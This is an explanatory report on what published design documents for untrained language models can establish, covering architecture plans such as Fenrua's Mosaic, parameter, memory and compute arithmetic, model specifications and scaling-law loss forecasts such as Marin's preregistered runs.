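# Model specifications published before any weights exist: what design documents for AI systems are for, and what they can bind

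## What exists before a model is trained

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It has two parts, code and weights. The code defines the structure of a neural network, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. The weights are the numbers inside that network, and training sets them. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) is a checklist from LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, for judging how open a model release is. It classifies the network's structure as code and the weights as data, and recommends distributing them separately.

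What a model knows and how it answers depend mostly on its weights, but developers publish network plans, training schedules, predicted scores, rules of conduct, safety promises and product names before training has set any. In this report, "design document" means any published text that describes a model nobody has trained yet. Knowing what physically exists at each step of making a model helps clarify what such a text can be about.

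### From code to a released model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of six models that can serve as a well-documented example. The team released the models' training data, logs and 380 checkpoints. The figures below are for the largest model unless another is named.

The work starts with the architecture. This model has 61 layers, represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers and has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. It is a mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") network uses every layer's weights to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network replaces part of most layers with many small networks, called experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a probability and sends the token only to the few with the highest. The result is a weighted sum, MoE(x) = Σ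 pᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, pᵢ(x) is the share the router gives it, and the sum includes only the chosen experts. In this model, the router picks 8 of 192 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

Most of the model's parameter count can be calculated from these few numbers. Each expert consists of three grids of 6,144 by 1,792 numbers, or about 33 million numbers. With 192 experts in each of the 58 layers that have them, that makes 367.8 billion, nearly all of the 379.2 billion parameters in the team's table. The nine experts used for any one token account for 17.2 billion of the model's 23.6 billion active parameters. At two bytes per number, the whole model should fill a file of 758 GB, which is the size of the file the team released. Anyone could have done these sums before the first training step, and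 an engineer could also have run the code to measure its speed and memory use. These figures help estimate the computing resources the model needs but not its quality, since a file of random numbers with the same shape would be exactly as big.

The phrase "before any weights exist" is slightly loose, and strictly means before training has changed the weights. Training has to start from something, so a program first fills the network with small random numbers. The model can then run, but it produces gibberish. Spreading the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens gives a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, of about 12.4, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. A fresh network's loss is usually close to that. At the end of pretraining, the K2 model's loss averaged 0.98.

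Before a large model has any trained weights, smaller related models may already have them, because developers settle the main design choices by experimenting on small networks. The K2 Team first planned to process about 67 million tokens per training step. They tested a scaled-down version of that batch, and another half its size, on dense networks roughly a tenth as wide as the final model. The smaller batch cut the final training loss by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On held-out text it improved the loss by 1.1% at best, and at one width it did slightly worse. The team halved the target to 34 million. This is fairly weak evidence for a setting used across trillions of tokens, but getting better evidence at full size would have required doing the run itself.

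Pretraining, the long first stage, comes next. The model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a leading system this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The K2 run took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. The system saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps, and the team usually kept one checkpoint per 5,000 steps for evaluation. Once pretraining starts, developers can measure the loss at every step and test any saved checkpoint on any benchmark.

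The logs also show that the finished model came from one line of checkpoints among many that the team abandoned. Near step 199,555 of one phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, worse than random guessing. The team restarted from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place until they went back to step 196,000. A little further on, they hit trouble again, and the run resumed more than forty times from a single checkpoint. Over all of pretraining, they rolled the model back 40 times. They also changed the data mixture just under halfway through, keeping the weights but discarding the optimiser state, which is the training program's running record of how to adjust them.

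Pretraining yields what developers call a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The K2 Team's "mid-training" used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective data and raised the length of text the model can process at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and the stages vary from one developer to the next. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, avoids this problem by counting any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage, in guidance that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reprints. The unclear boundaries between stages also make models harder to compare. Because the K2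 mid-training data already contain conversations and records of models using tools, the team warn that their intermediate checkpoints have an advantage over other developers' base models and a disadvantage against finished ones.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good outputs. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions (which included learning when to abstain). They then merged the five sets of weights in a few minutes and fine-tuned the result. The whole stage took 13.3 days, and for part of that time no single set of weights was the model. Much of a model's manner also comes from post-training,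 and developers do not fully control it. In The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, describes the personality of each new version as changing unpredictably.

Evaluation runs alongside all this and continues after it. It produces results, each of which belongs to a particular checkpoint, whatever name the table uses. For example, two of the smaller K2 models tended to fall into repetitive loops, so the team gave them a short extra round of training. Their published scores on two benchmarks come from these later checkpoints.

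Release can mean different things. A developer may offer the weights for download, or keep them and let outsiders send queries through an interface. The public often uses a larger system built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Among open releases, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a download gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller mixture-of-experts model released with checkpoints from every major training stage. Outsiders who have the files can repeat the developer's tests and invent their own. Through an interface they can only observe answers, and the developer may change the model behind it.

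### Two meanings of "model specification"

"Model specification" can refer to the shape of the network or to the model's intended behaviour. *FML Mosaic 527B*, a public design released without weights by the Australian company Fenrua Labs, specifies 64 stages of 32 experts each and a width of 12,288. OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example from it, in which a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get the plan without first having to justify the business.

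Neither kind of specification determines the other. A network with 64 layers could lecture the tobacco entrepreneur or help him, and a helpful model could have any number of layers. OpenAI calls its document an interface, not an implementation, and deliberately leaves training recipes out of it. A reader can check a claim about the network's shape almost immediately by opening the weight file, but checking a claim about behaviour takes many test conversations, which cover only the situations that testers thought to try. "Architecture plan" and "behaviour specification" are clearer names for the two kinds.

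### Who writes design documents, and for whom

Those are two of six kinds.

- Engineers write an architecture plan for other engineers, so that code, chips and budget can all fit the same network.
- A training plan, by the research team for colleagues and sometimes for outside reviewers, sets out the data, compute, schedule and settings of a run before it starts.
- Researchers make a forecast of a model's loss or scores, either for the managers who must decide whether a run is worth its cost or for other scientists who want to test a theory of how models scale.
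- A behaviour specification comes from research, policy, legal and product staff, and gives employees, users and regulators a common text to argue over and to measure the model against.
- Company leaders set safety conditions for a run, addressed to their own staff and to governments and the public, in order to say what must be in place before training may begin or continue.
- A product announcement goes from executives or marketing staff to customers and investors, and its purpose is to influence what they buy or wait for.

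Real documents mix policy proposals with news about planned models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026, set out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. It also reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to strengthen security and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). The Associated Press story, which WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. This safety condition is also a product announcement to customers and shareholders.

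Documents written after training differ because they describe a model that can be measured. A model card accompanies a finished model and, according to LF AI & Data's framework, should cover its details, intended uses, evaluation results, risks and the measures taken against them. A system card similarly describes the model together with the filters, tools and other safeguards around it, though developers use the two names loosely. If a card gives a benchmark score, that score is either correct or incorrect for the model's weights.

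Cards can still be incomplete. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's concession in an earlier essay, from September 2026, that although Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A card can therefore mislead by leaving out a bad result. Until training happens, a design document has no results to report, so a reader can check little beyond whether the plan is consistent with itself.

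### Five status words, and why names run ahead of them

Five words mark how far a model has come.

| Status | What exists | What people can test |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Text, perhaps code, perhaps small trial models; the main run has not begun | Whether the numbers add up and the code runs |
| In training | Weights that change at every step, and a trail of checkpoints | Loss, and benchmark scores of checkpoints, for those with access |
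| Trained | Weights that the developer has finished adjusting | Anything, though often only for insiders |
| Evaluated | The finished weights and a record of test results | Whether the results hold up, if the developer lets others repeat the tests |
| Released | Weights or a service that outsiders can reach | Behaviour; with downloadable weights, also shape and size |

Developers test models throughout training, so "evaluated" here means that someone has tested the finished weights. A model's development can also stop at any row.

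A model in any row can have a public name, because a name is easy to give and isn't attached to a particular file. Fenrua Labs' *Fenrua V1* gives a public name, with "Mini" and "Pro" versions, to a family that has no completed training run and no settled architecture. On its profile page, the company describes its model names as targets, not evidence of completed training. Larger developers name models early for commercial reasons. In June 2024 Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for later that year. By December the promise had disappeared from its website, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model was trained and that Anthropic was using it internally to improve a smaller one. If that is right, the publicly named model had reached "trained" but not "released". Names also become public through leaks.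 OpenAI's codename Orion became known when The Information reported on an unannounced model that the company had been training.

Disclosure to investors gives companies that sell shares another reason to talk early. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* traces Anthropic's postponed run to the risk factors in its share prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, a month before Amodei's essay. The author doesn't admire the company, but thinks the legal risk of a false prospectus makes it likely that Anthropic did move something. He also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's word for whether a closed model is planned or already in training.

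## What an architecture plan fixes and what it leaves open

FML Mosaic 527B, the design Fenrua Labs released without weights, is a convenient example because it consists almost entirely of an architecture plan. Its repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, contains documents about a mixture-of-experts network, but no tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and no software to run the network. Fenrua Labs put it online around 26 July 2026, judging by a copy of the company's organisation page. The details below come from a copy of the repository page dated 31 July.

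### The Mosaic record

The network would have 64 stages, roughly what other developers call layers, in eight cycles of eight. Each stage would have 32 experts. The router would pick two experts for each token in the 48 ordinary stages and three in the 16 "junction" stages. The width would be 12,288, meaning that 12,288 numbers represent each token. Attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, would have 96 parallel heads, each 128 numbers wide. The vocabulary target is 196,608 tokens. The network would also have 96,000 rows of learned "anchors". Fenrua gives a parameter count to the last digit.

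Fenrua Labs qualifies nearly every line of this plan. The "527B" in the name is a design target, not a count of anything that exists. The company has a small test suite that checks pieces of the mathematics on made-up inputs, but nobody has run the whole network. Its current tokenizer tool supports only up to 65,536 entries, exactly a third of the planned vocabulary. Training can't start because there is no approved list of training files, no human authorisation and no inventory of machines.

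It also sets seven conditions that it must meet, with "independent, reviewable evidence", before anyone may describe a future Mosaic release as a trained model. In plainer words than Fenrua's, they are:

1. an approved list of training files, recording where each came from and the right to use it;
2. a tokenizer that Fenrua made itself, with a record of how;
3. an inventory of its own computers, set against the least memory that the design needs;
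4. a fresh training run that takes in no weights from any outside model;
5. working software that demonstrably follows the published mathematics;
6. a count of the actual tables of weights, and a training record, both tied to this architecture;
7. original release files in Fenrua's own format, with evaluation evidence.

Most of these concern where the model came from and whether it is the network in the plan. The fourth, for example, would stop the company from filling part of the network with another developer's open weights. None of them sets a minimum score, so a poor model could meet all seven as long as somebody had evaluated it. That seems right for a definition of "trained", since a badly trained model is still trained. But Fenrua doesn't name anyone who would review the evidence, which is a weakness.

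### Checking the sums

The published figures agree with each other. For each token, 48 stages select two experts and 16 select three, making 144 selections out of 2,048 experts (64 stages × 32 experts), or 7.0%. The 96 heads of 128 numbers each add up to the width of 12,288. The main network's 527,044,706,304 parameters and the small control parts' 30,746,821 add up to the stated total of 527,075,453,125.

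The main total also passes a less obvious check. In a network of this type, nearly every table of weights has one side as long as the width, so the total should be a multiple of 12,288, and it is (12,288 × 42,891,008). An invented number would pass that test about once in 12,000 tries, which suggests that Fenrua added up a list of tables rather than choosing a total to suit the name.

CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is a small model that a volunteer project has published for its members to train together. Its description gives about 502 million parameters in one sentence and 657,787,392 in a table. The listed shape shows that the table is right. The vocabulary table has 151,669 rows of 1,536 numbers, or 233.0 million. Each of the 24 layers has 5.9 million numbers for attention and 11.8 million for the rest of its main work, or 424.7 million across all layers. Adding 150,528 scaling and offset values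 gives 657,787,392. The same shape with a vocabulary of about 50,000 would give 502 million, so the sentence probably dates from an earlier version with a different tokenizer. The stated file size, about 1.0 GB at two bytes per number, also matches the 502 million figure. It should be about 1.3 GB.

### Memory

At two bytes per parameter, Mosaic's weights would fill 1.05 terabytes. Just holding them would take fourteen GPUs (the specialised chips that run and train models) with 80 GB of memory each. A token uses only 7% of the experts, but the next token may use different ones, so the machine has to hold them all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier mixture of experts, likewise needs the memory of a model with 47 billion parameters but the computation of one with 13 billion.

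Training needs far more memory, because the training program keeps several extra numbers for every parameter. For Quantum47Vision's *raw-250m*, another small untrained model, the estimated training state is 3.98 GB for 248.91 million parameters, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, training Mosaic would require 8.4 terabytes, or at least 106 of the same GPUs.

Even that leaves out the intermediate results, which training needs again when it works backwards through the network. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works out an example with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and 4 million tokens per training step. Keeping every intermediate result would take 84 terabytes, or 126 terabytes at Mosaic's width by the same formula. In practice engineers keep a fraction and recalculate the rest, which saves memory but takes more time.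 How much they keep depends on the number of tokens per step and the machines available, both of which belong in a training plan.

### The rule for compute

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is approximately the number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the layers. Calculating how the error would change with each weight takes two more operations, and calculating how it would change with each layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the previous layer, takes another two.

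For a mixture of experts, N has to be the number of active parameters. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the total number, but its formula is for dense models, where the total and active counts are the same. *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database of AI models, says to count only the experts in use. Using Mosaic's full 527 billion parameters instead of the 40 billion active ones would make the result about thirteen times higher.

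Fenrua's page has no active-parameter figure, and the company warns that its 144 selections are not one. The page also omits the sizes of individual experts and refers readers to a separate architecture record for the full dimensions. With an active-parameter figure, a reader can estimate those sizes, as Mixtral shows. If s is the number of parameters every token uses and e is the number in one expert, summed over all the layers, then Mixtral's total is s + 8e = 47 billion and its active count is s + 2e = 13 billion. This gives about 5.7 billion for each expert and 1.7 billion for the shared part. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 5.25 billion and 5 billion instead, but these would make 15.5 billion active.) For Mosaic, a reader has only the equation for the total, which is not enough to calculate either size.

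Still, it's possible to put a rough floor under the answer. If the network consisted entirely of experts, 7.0% of 527 billion would be 37 billion. Let us assume 40 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. The run would then need

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

EleutherAI, a research group, calculates training time by dividing the compute by the number of GPUs and the speed each achieves. The European Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU at 989 trillion operations per second. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is a fair middle value. At that speed, Mosaic would take 6 billion GPU-seconds, or about 1.7 million GPU-hours. A thousand GPUs would need 69 days, and each dollar charged per GPU-hour would add about $1.7 million to the cost.

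Forty billion is probably an underestimate. Conventional attention at this width uses four 12,288 by 12,288 grids of weights in every stage, and every token passes through all of them. Over 64 stages, that is 38.7 billion parameters, not counting the experts. Adding 7.0% of the remaining parameters gives about 73 billion active parameters and 3.0 million GPU-hours. Fenrua may use a form of attention with fewer parameters, as Crowd-v1 does by having sixteen heads share four sets of some of these weights.

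The largest K2 model, whose training the previous section described, and Trinity Large, from Arcee AI and its partners, are included as comparisons because both have been trained. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The GPU-hours in every row of the table are calculated from the speed assumed above, so they are not records of what the trained models used.

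| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute by the rule | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 million |
| Largest K2 model | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million |
| Mosaic, 40 billion active | 527 billion | assumed | 10 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million |
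| Mosaic, conventional attention | 527 billion | 73 billion (assumed) | 10 trillion (assumed) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 million |

Mosaic would therefore take more compute to train than either of the others, despite using fewer tokens, mainly because each token would use so much of the network. This comparison doesn't show whether Fenrua can carry out the run. The company doesn't claim to have the machines, and it says in its third condition that an inventory alone would not prove they were sufficient.

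The rule also omits the work of attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones and grows with the length of the passage. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of omitted to counted work in a typical dense network as the passage length divided by eight times the width. For a dense network as wide as Mosaic, that would be about 8% with passages of 8,000 tokens, and the omitted work would equal the counted work at about 98,000 tokens. The ratio is larger in a mixture of experts, because the counted work per token is smaller.

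The number of training tokens is a much bigger uncertainty, and an architecture plan doesn't contain it. One unnamed example in the European Commission's guidelines is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. It took more compute than a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion. The Commission wants developers' compute estimates to be accurate to within 30%, even when they are made before training has finished. A developer with a training plan might manage that, but an outsider with only the architecture can't. The Mosaic estimate probably deserves no better than the middle grade on Epoch AI's confidence scale. That grade allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

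### Weights that nobody has trained

Some repositories contain even less than Mosaic's. *Mesko Legacy LLM* is a "7B blueprint" with a placeholder for the configuration and no weights, not even random ones. Its developer keeps the internal design private, so a reader can work out only that the weights would fill about 14 GB at two bytes each. The developer does say that the model is untrained and that its behaviour will depend on the training data.

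Crowd-v1 and raw-250m, however, do come with weight files. A program can load raw-250m like any finished model, and the file is exactly the size the listed shape implies, but its numbers are random. CrowdGPT drew most of Crowd-v1's numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical size of 0.02. Like any untrained network, the model would produce only gibberish.

Both developers started their random-number generators from the same setting, or seed, 42. A computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, so anyone who runs the same code with the same seed should get the same file. The code, the shape and the seed therefore determine everything in the 1.3 GB of Crowd-v1 weights, and information from outside comes in through training.

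An untrained weight file can still be useful. CrowdGPT's members need a common starting point and format to train one model together, and a published checksum lets each of them confirm that the download is intact. Quantum47Vision offers its file for teaching and for experiments with pretraining. Both pages clearly label the weights as random. A reader can't tell from a weight file's size whether the model has been trained, even if the size matches the claimed parameter count, so it makes sense that Fenrua's sixth condition requires a training record as well as a count of the weights.

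### Same shape, different model

Two networks can match in shape, size and compute and still learn different things. *EMO* (2026) compares two mixture-of-experts models, each with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The researchers trained both on the same 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. The models differed only in their training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. One model's objective was meant to make its experts form separate modules. An architecture plan would describe the two models identically.

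The same paper shows that more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Its ordinary version, without the special objective, consistently beat OLMoE, an earlier open model trained on five times as many tokens from the same data. The researchers credit small changes to the network: adding an expert that processes every token, moving one of the steps that keep the numbers in a steady range, and removing another. These are architectural choices, so an architecture plan does contain some information about quality. But researchers had to train models to find out how much these choices helped, because they couldn't have worked that out from the number of layers and experts.

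This is a particular difficulty for Mosaic because several of its parts are Fenrua's own, including a scheme for marking word order called Phase Braid and a set of 16-slot "thread relays". When a plan uses familiar parts, an engineer can look at earlier models for a hint of how they will perform. Fenrua has published no trial results for its own parts, even on a small network.

Readers also can't tell from the headline figures how smoothly training will go. Trinity Large and the largest K2 model are both mixtures of experts of similar total size. The K2 Team rolled their model back 40 times during pretraining, whereas *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* reports no sudden jumps in the loss. Arcee's design includes a new method for spreading work evenly among the experts, which may have helped, but the runs also differed in many other ways.

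The compute rule doesn't distinguish new training tokens from repeated ones. One of the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the formula counts the same as 10 trillion different tokens. The difference can greatly affect the model, because repetition encourages overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data. Its experiments include eleven small networks that each use 81.8 million parameters per token and train on 1.6 billion tokens. The rule gives them all the same compute, although their total sizes range from 81.8 million to 764.6 million parameters.

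This could matter for Fenrua. The company says it will favour sources under permissive licences such as Apache-2.0 and MIT, and will reject or set aside anything with unclear rights. This careful policy reduces the supply of text. A developer with too little text for a large sparse network has to train for less time, repeat the data or relax the policy. Fenrua hasn't published its corpus, so outsiders can't tell whether it will face that choice.

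Fenrua Labs wants an assistant that challenges weak reasoning, admits uncertainty and is occasionally funny. The network's shape does not determine any of this behaviour, which would have to come from the training text and post-training. The plan gives the model's size, a minimum for its memory and a rough idea of its cost, but leaves open the quality of the data and the model's skill and behaviour. Even with the data and settings fixed, repeated runs can turn out differently, and researchers can forecast the loss much better than particular skills.

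### How the plan changed

The size and the cost hold only while the developer keeps the plan. A company record, in a copy dated 5 August 2026, lists three planned models with 5.27 billion, 52.7 billion and 527 billion parameters. Fenrua Labs intended the smallest as a "free community release through Hugging Face", which most readers would take to mean a download. But according to the page for Fenrua V1, in a copy dated 6 August, the company now plans no public weights for any of the three models, and people would use the smallest through a service that Fenrua controls.

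On the V1 page, Fenrua Labs calls FML-Mosaic-527B a "legacy public identifier" and marks the final architecture "NOT FROZEN". It says it doesn't currently intend to publish the architecture configuration, the tokenizer or the exact contents of the training data. The record is undated and the copies show only when each text was online, so it is hard to tell how quickly the company changed its mind. The two texts may have contradicted each other for a while.

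The change makes the seven conditions harder to apply. They called for reviewable evidence of the training files and a count of the weights tied to the published design. If the configuration and the data stay private, a hired reviewer could still check these, but the public could not. The V1 page lists the evidence that the company intends to publish before any release claim. That list goes further than the seven conditions in some respects, including raw benchmark results and tests for safety, privacy and bias, but it does not require the finished model to match the Mosaic design.

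Fenrua did not break its word over this, because it had called the size a target and the shapes proposals, given no release date, and sold nothing based on them. A small company that labels its plans this plainly treats its readers better than one that presents a hope as a schedule. These honest labels also leave Fenrua free to replace every number in the plan.

Fenrua released the Mosaic documents under an Apache-2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, use and adapt them. It can't easily withdraw that permission, so anyone with a copy of the design may keep working from it whatever Fenrua decides to build.

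## Which training results can be forecast in advance

Fenrua's plan for Mosaic gives the size of a network but not its quality. A developer who also has a training plan can use the network's size and the number of training tokens to predict the loss at the end of pretraining, often to within 1%. It is much harder to predict whether the model will write working programs or solve a given kind of problem, or how it will act in situations that its testers didn't think of.

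### Reading a large run off small ones

To forecast the loss, researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their final losses and extend it to the size of the large model. The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word of a sentence with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. The researchers choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit their measurements.

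The 2022 constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The paper's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss by the same formula is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. By the compute rule, the two runs used roughly the same amount of computation, so the formula implies that Gopher was too big and trained on too few tokens, and Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model.

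The constants were less reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered most of the measurements from one of the Chinchilla paper's charts, fitted the curve again, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They also pointed out that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs.

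The dispute hardly matters for Chinchilla itself, because the new constants give a loss of 1.97, within 2% of the old figure. It matters more for larger training runs. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 200 times Chinchilla's compute, the old constants give 1.80 and the new ones 1.88. The old forecast is lower than the new E, so under the new fit no model of any size could reach it.

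Part of the trouble comes from how researchers choose their small runs. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examine the common practice of giving every run the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose that number is 20, so D = 20N, and suppose that α and β are equal, as they nearly are in many fits. The formula then shrinks to

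L = E + (A + B/20^β)/N^α.

The measurements determine the value of the bracket but not how much of it comes from A and how much from B. Two teams could split it differently, fit the data equally well and make very different predictions for a model with 800 tokens per parameter. If the exponents are only nearly equal, the data contain a little information about the split, but small measurement errors can hide it. Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters among the small runs solves this problem.

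A forecast's stated margin of error may be too small. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show with simulated data that standard confidence intervals are too narrow at compute levels beyond those of the fitted runs. The usual calculation assumes that the curve has the right form, which a forecaster can't check far outside the data.

The first prominent forecast for a leading commercial model was for GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 describes a simpler curve, L = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss and C is training compute. OpenAI fitted it to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at its early results. The final loss was very close to the curve. However, OpenAI published the forecast and the result on the same day. It could have left out a failed forecast, so the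 case shows that such forecasts can succeed but not how often they do.

### Marin's forecasts in public

Marin, an open project for training language models, publishes its forecasts before running experiments. The team opens an "issue", a dated discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, for an experiment and adds the results there afterwards. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links these pages to short conclusions. Many of these are unexciting, and publishing them gives readers more reason to trust the successes. In three tests, adding reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers or Stack Exchange late in training made no major improvement. The team also tried a well-known method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones, and judged it "not worth it compared to our heuristic version".

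The project's main study of forecasting is Delphi. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the study's models, describes a fixed recipe for turning a compute budget into a network and its settings. The team set a series of budgets and trained several models at each, some larger with less text and some smaller with more. At a given budget, the loss is lowest between the extremes, and researchers extend the line formed by the lowest points at successive budgets. This design also varies the number of tokens per parameter. The model on that page has about one, whereas Delphi's largest run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, has 24.

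The largest run used 10²³ FLOP. The team preregistered a forecast of its final loss, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small error in forecasting loss can correspond to a much larger difference in compute. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, near Chinchilla's own size, halving the compute raises the loss by only about 1%, so a forecast that misses by 1% is about as far off as one that gets the compute budget wrong by a factor of two. The Delphi forecast's 0.2% error corresponds to a difference of about 15% in compute. Marin's own curve will differ somewhat, but by this estimate the forecast was very good.

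The next public test was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, again trained with 10²³ FLOP. By the compute rule, that means about a trillion tokens. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026), a post collected by the website Backlist, reports that the Marin team preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 when they launched the run in spring 2026. Backlist's summary says the run beat the forecast, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of it. If both are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

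It is good news when a model beats its forecast, but the forecast was still wrong, and a cautious team could beat every forecast by setting it too high. A 1% margin is also wider than Delphi's 0.2%. That is unsurprising for a new kind of network, and the team deserves credit for giving a forecast to three decimal places that anyone could check against the result.

The 129B run also shows that a scaling curve's forecasts apply only to the recipe it was fitted to. Hall reports that the run's recipe was 6.7 times as efficient in theory as Delphi's dense recipe, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips the team used. Someone who had used the Delphi curve to forecast the loss of Marin's next model at 10²³ FLOP would therefore have set it too high. Forecasting a developer's models several years ahead would also require forecasting what new ideas its researchers will have.

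In August 2026, the team began a run about 25 times larger, to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the organisation that Marin belongs to, announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. It expected pretraining to finish on December 1. In early September, Hall said the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching the team's predictions.

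Pretraining finished on November 5, nearly four weeks early. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks several changes on its loss chart: a new way of passing tokens between chips, an update to the data mix, a second phase of data and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once. The number of tokens per step stayed at 46.1 million throughout. Anyone comparing the final Paloma score with the forecast needs to know which of these changes the forecast allowed for. If the team changed the data for reasons that came up during the run, the forecast was for a slightly different model, and a hit or a miss is somewhat weaker evidence of how good the forecasting method is.

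Small runs can also help set the training plan. The team used them to fit a formula for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Under the formula, doubling the number of training tokens lowers the rate by about a fifth, and a wider network needs a lower rate. The engineers could therefore calculate a starting value for the 535B run, although fitting the formula took many small trained models.

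### When the run doesn't follow the plan

A loss forecast assumes that training will stay stable, and small runs are a poor guide to whether it will. Marin's earlier model with 32 billion parameters is a well-documented example. According to Marin's retrospective, the team deliberately reused the recipe from its model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was a dense network in the style of Meta's Llama 3, with 64 layers and a width of 5,120. The plan allowed for changes along the way, but the team had not intended to change the architecture.

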